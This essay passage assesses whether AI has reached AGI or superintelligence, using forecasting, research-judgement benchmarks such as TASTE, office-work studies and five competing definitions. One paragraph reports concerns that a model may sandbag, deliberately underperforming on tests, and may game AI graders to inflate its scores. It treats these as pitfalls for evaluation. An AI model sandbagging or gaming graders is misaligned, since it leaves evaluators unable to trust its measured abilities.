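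Forecasts extend impartial checking to subjects without proofs or rules, because the outcomes eventually become known. A common way to score a forecast is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose each of a series of events has an 80% chance of happening. A forecaster who always says 80% averages 0.16, and one who always says 70% averages 0.17. That difference is small compared with the luck in each event, so it takes about 256 independent events to detect it at the usual level of statistical confidence. If each event takes ten years to resolve, the test can't help anyone who has to decide today whether a system is superintelligent.

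Research gives quicker feedback. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) had six AI models propose small experiments based on recent papers and predict which would succeed. A separate program then tried to run all 415. The predictions beat a base rate but were not measurably better than those of a fresh copy of the same model that saw only the paper and the written plans. The models also ranked their proposals, but their top choices were not clearly better than the experiments they had written down first.

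*IdeaTaste* (2026) judged research proposals from six models against the papers that people published in 2026. The models read the literature up to 2025 in four fields and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. They took up the same tasks and methods as human researchers, but rarely arrived at the same concrete plans.

A brilliant idea that no human would have in 2026 counts as a miss on this test, so a superintelligence could score badly. Experts also judged the proposals without knowing who wrote them, which partly addresses this problem. They gave the lowest ratings to the AI ideas that appeared in no human paper. This suggests most of those ideas were poor, although human experts can fail to recognise an idea that is ahead of its time.

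### Judging research and doing office work

The clearest examples of AI trailing people come from work that no machine can check. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can tell good AI safety research proposals from bad ones. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal, discussed it in pairs and revised their scores. The test consists of 92 pairs of proposals for which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one at least two points higher than the other.

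Models that were settling famous problems in mathematics could not reliably tell which of two proposals a working researcher would prefer. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and every other model was close to the 50% expected from guessing. In a rerun, Sarah Wang's *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026) found that two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

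This evidence is weaker than it looks. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time, and the models had no discussion. A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong worked out that people spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. A co-author agreed that it might be fairer to conclude that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have talked. Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. On pairs that answered the same question, Baig and colleagues found that models paid too much attention to how closely each proposal followed its prompt, though they had been told not to.

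More fundamentally, TASTE's answer key consists of researchers' opinions. The test can show that a model fails to predict those opinions, but a model with much better judgement than the researchers would fail too. Testing results instead avoids this problem, and the evidence from such a test points in the opposite direction. *TasteVal* (2026) compared AI with 24 experts at designing experiments for eight tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 beat the expert baseline.

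A model that guesses on 92 pairs will usually score between 40% and 60%. A score well below that range would mean that the model could tell the proposals apart but chose the ones people had rejected, because it disagreed with them or wasn't trying. Mowshowitz (2026) warns in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that users of GPT-6.2 Astra have to worry about sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. He adds that the model is very good at producing what an AI grader will like, which could inflate its marks on any test with AI judges. Neither problem affects a correct proof, because a system can't produce one without the ability. Failure on a test is always more ambiguous, because the system may have underperformed on purpose.

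AI's performance on ordinary office work is stronger evidence that it has gaps. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI, the research group where the study was carried out. None met the standard the group expects of an employee, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead its index of AI capabilities. Mowshowitz's explanation for Astra is that it can solve extremely hard problems but has extreme difficulty working out what the user wanted. 凤凰网 reports that Astra made no progress in seven days when a developer set it to rewrite the programming language TypeScript in another language.

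### Five definitions applied to the evidence

Whether these systems have crossed the threshold depends on the definition. The table lists separate verdicts for open problems in mathematics, where AI is strongest, and for the definition as a whole.

| Definition | Open problems in mathematics | Overall | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, Level 5 | Met | Not met | AI settles open problems faster than anyone, but falls short of a competent employee at some office work |
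| AI Futures Project, ASI | Undecidable | Not met | Nobody can measure the required margin in mathematics, and AI doesn't yet match top experts at virtually all tasks |
| Genewein and colleagues, expert collective | Met, if the field's record counts | Not met | AI settled more of the top 100 problems in six months than the whole field had in 34 years, but it has no such lead at virtually all tasks |
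| Best possible human | Undecidable | Not met | Nobody knows what a possible mathematician could do, but actual people still win at some important tasks |
| Sanders–Casar bill | Met in this domain | Undecidable | The answer depends on who "human" means, how a court counts tasks and whether AI could defeat humanity |

Whether AI has crossed the AI Futures threshold in mathematics depends on the scale. If the scale counts famous problems solved, the median professional scores zero and even the best living mathematicians score very low, so AI's lead is far more than twice their lead over the median. The project's own method uses standard deviations among imaginary experts, and nobody knows how to place a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on that scale.

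The verdict under Genewein and colleagues' definition is generous in one respect, because the experts in that definition coordinate well and concentrate on one problem for ten years, while real mathematicians work on thousands of different ones. Nobody has ever put 30,000 people to work on the Riemann hypothesis, so the fact that it has gone unsolved for so long doesn't prove that such a group would have failed.

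The standard of the best possible human is easier to apply than it first seems, because a system fails it at any task where an ordinary person still does better, and fails it overall if there are enough such tasks. Uncertainty about how well a human could possibly perform will matter only once people no longer do better than the system at any task.

The Sanders–Casar bill's threshold is the only one of the five that current systems might already meet. If "human" means a typical adult, today's best models probably outperform one at most mental tasks, and their makers would be breaking the law if the bill passed. If it means a skilled professional, the Epoch AI results suggest the models don't. The bill's power test can't settle the question, because nobody can run it directly.

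All the "not met" verdicts are based on models that outsiders can test. djbinder notes that Alpöge worked with internal Claude models, and companies don't have to publish how well such models do at office work or research judgement. A lab could cross one of these thresholds before anyone outside had evidence of it.

### Claims that the threshold is already behind us

People have been saying for years that AGI has arrived. In 2023, *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, an essay by the AI researchers Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig, argued that the models of the day were flawed but general. The economist Tyler Cowen said much the same of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025, and asked doubters how much smarter they had expected AGI to be. OpenAI's Greg Brockman spoke more cautiously in making a similar claim about GPT-6 Astra. If AGI means matching a median adult at most mental tasks,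 these claims are reasonable, and the evidence for them has become much stronger since 2023. But the claims don't meet Anthony Aguirre's definition, which requires top-expert performance at essentially everything.

Claims about superintelligence tend to be narrower than they sound. In August 2026, Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quoted a prediction that AI would "very shortly" become "robustly superhuman at what professional mathematicians currently do". By December, djbinder had written that AI had become superhuman at finding solutions to open problems. On the evidence above, djbinder is right. But finding solutions is only part of a mathematician's work, which also includes choosing questions and explaining answers, and mathematics is only one field.

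AI is already vastly better than humans at many tasks, so some people say that superintelligence is here. The usual reply is that the word means a vast lead at essentially all important tasks, and that an AI with such a lead could easily do their jobs. This test is sensible but unstable, because jobs change in response to AI. A chatbot from late 2025 could have done many of the jobs advertised on the freelance site Upwork in 2022. Customers now try a chatbot first and advertise only what it can't do, so the jobs on the site always seem to be beyond AI. Examiners could avoid this problem by testing systems on a fixed sample of the 2022 advertisements, and on a new sample each year to show which work still needs people.
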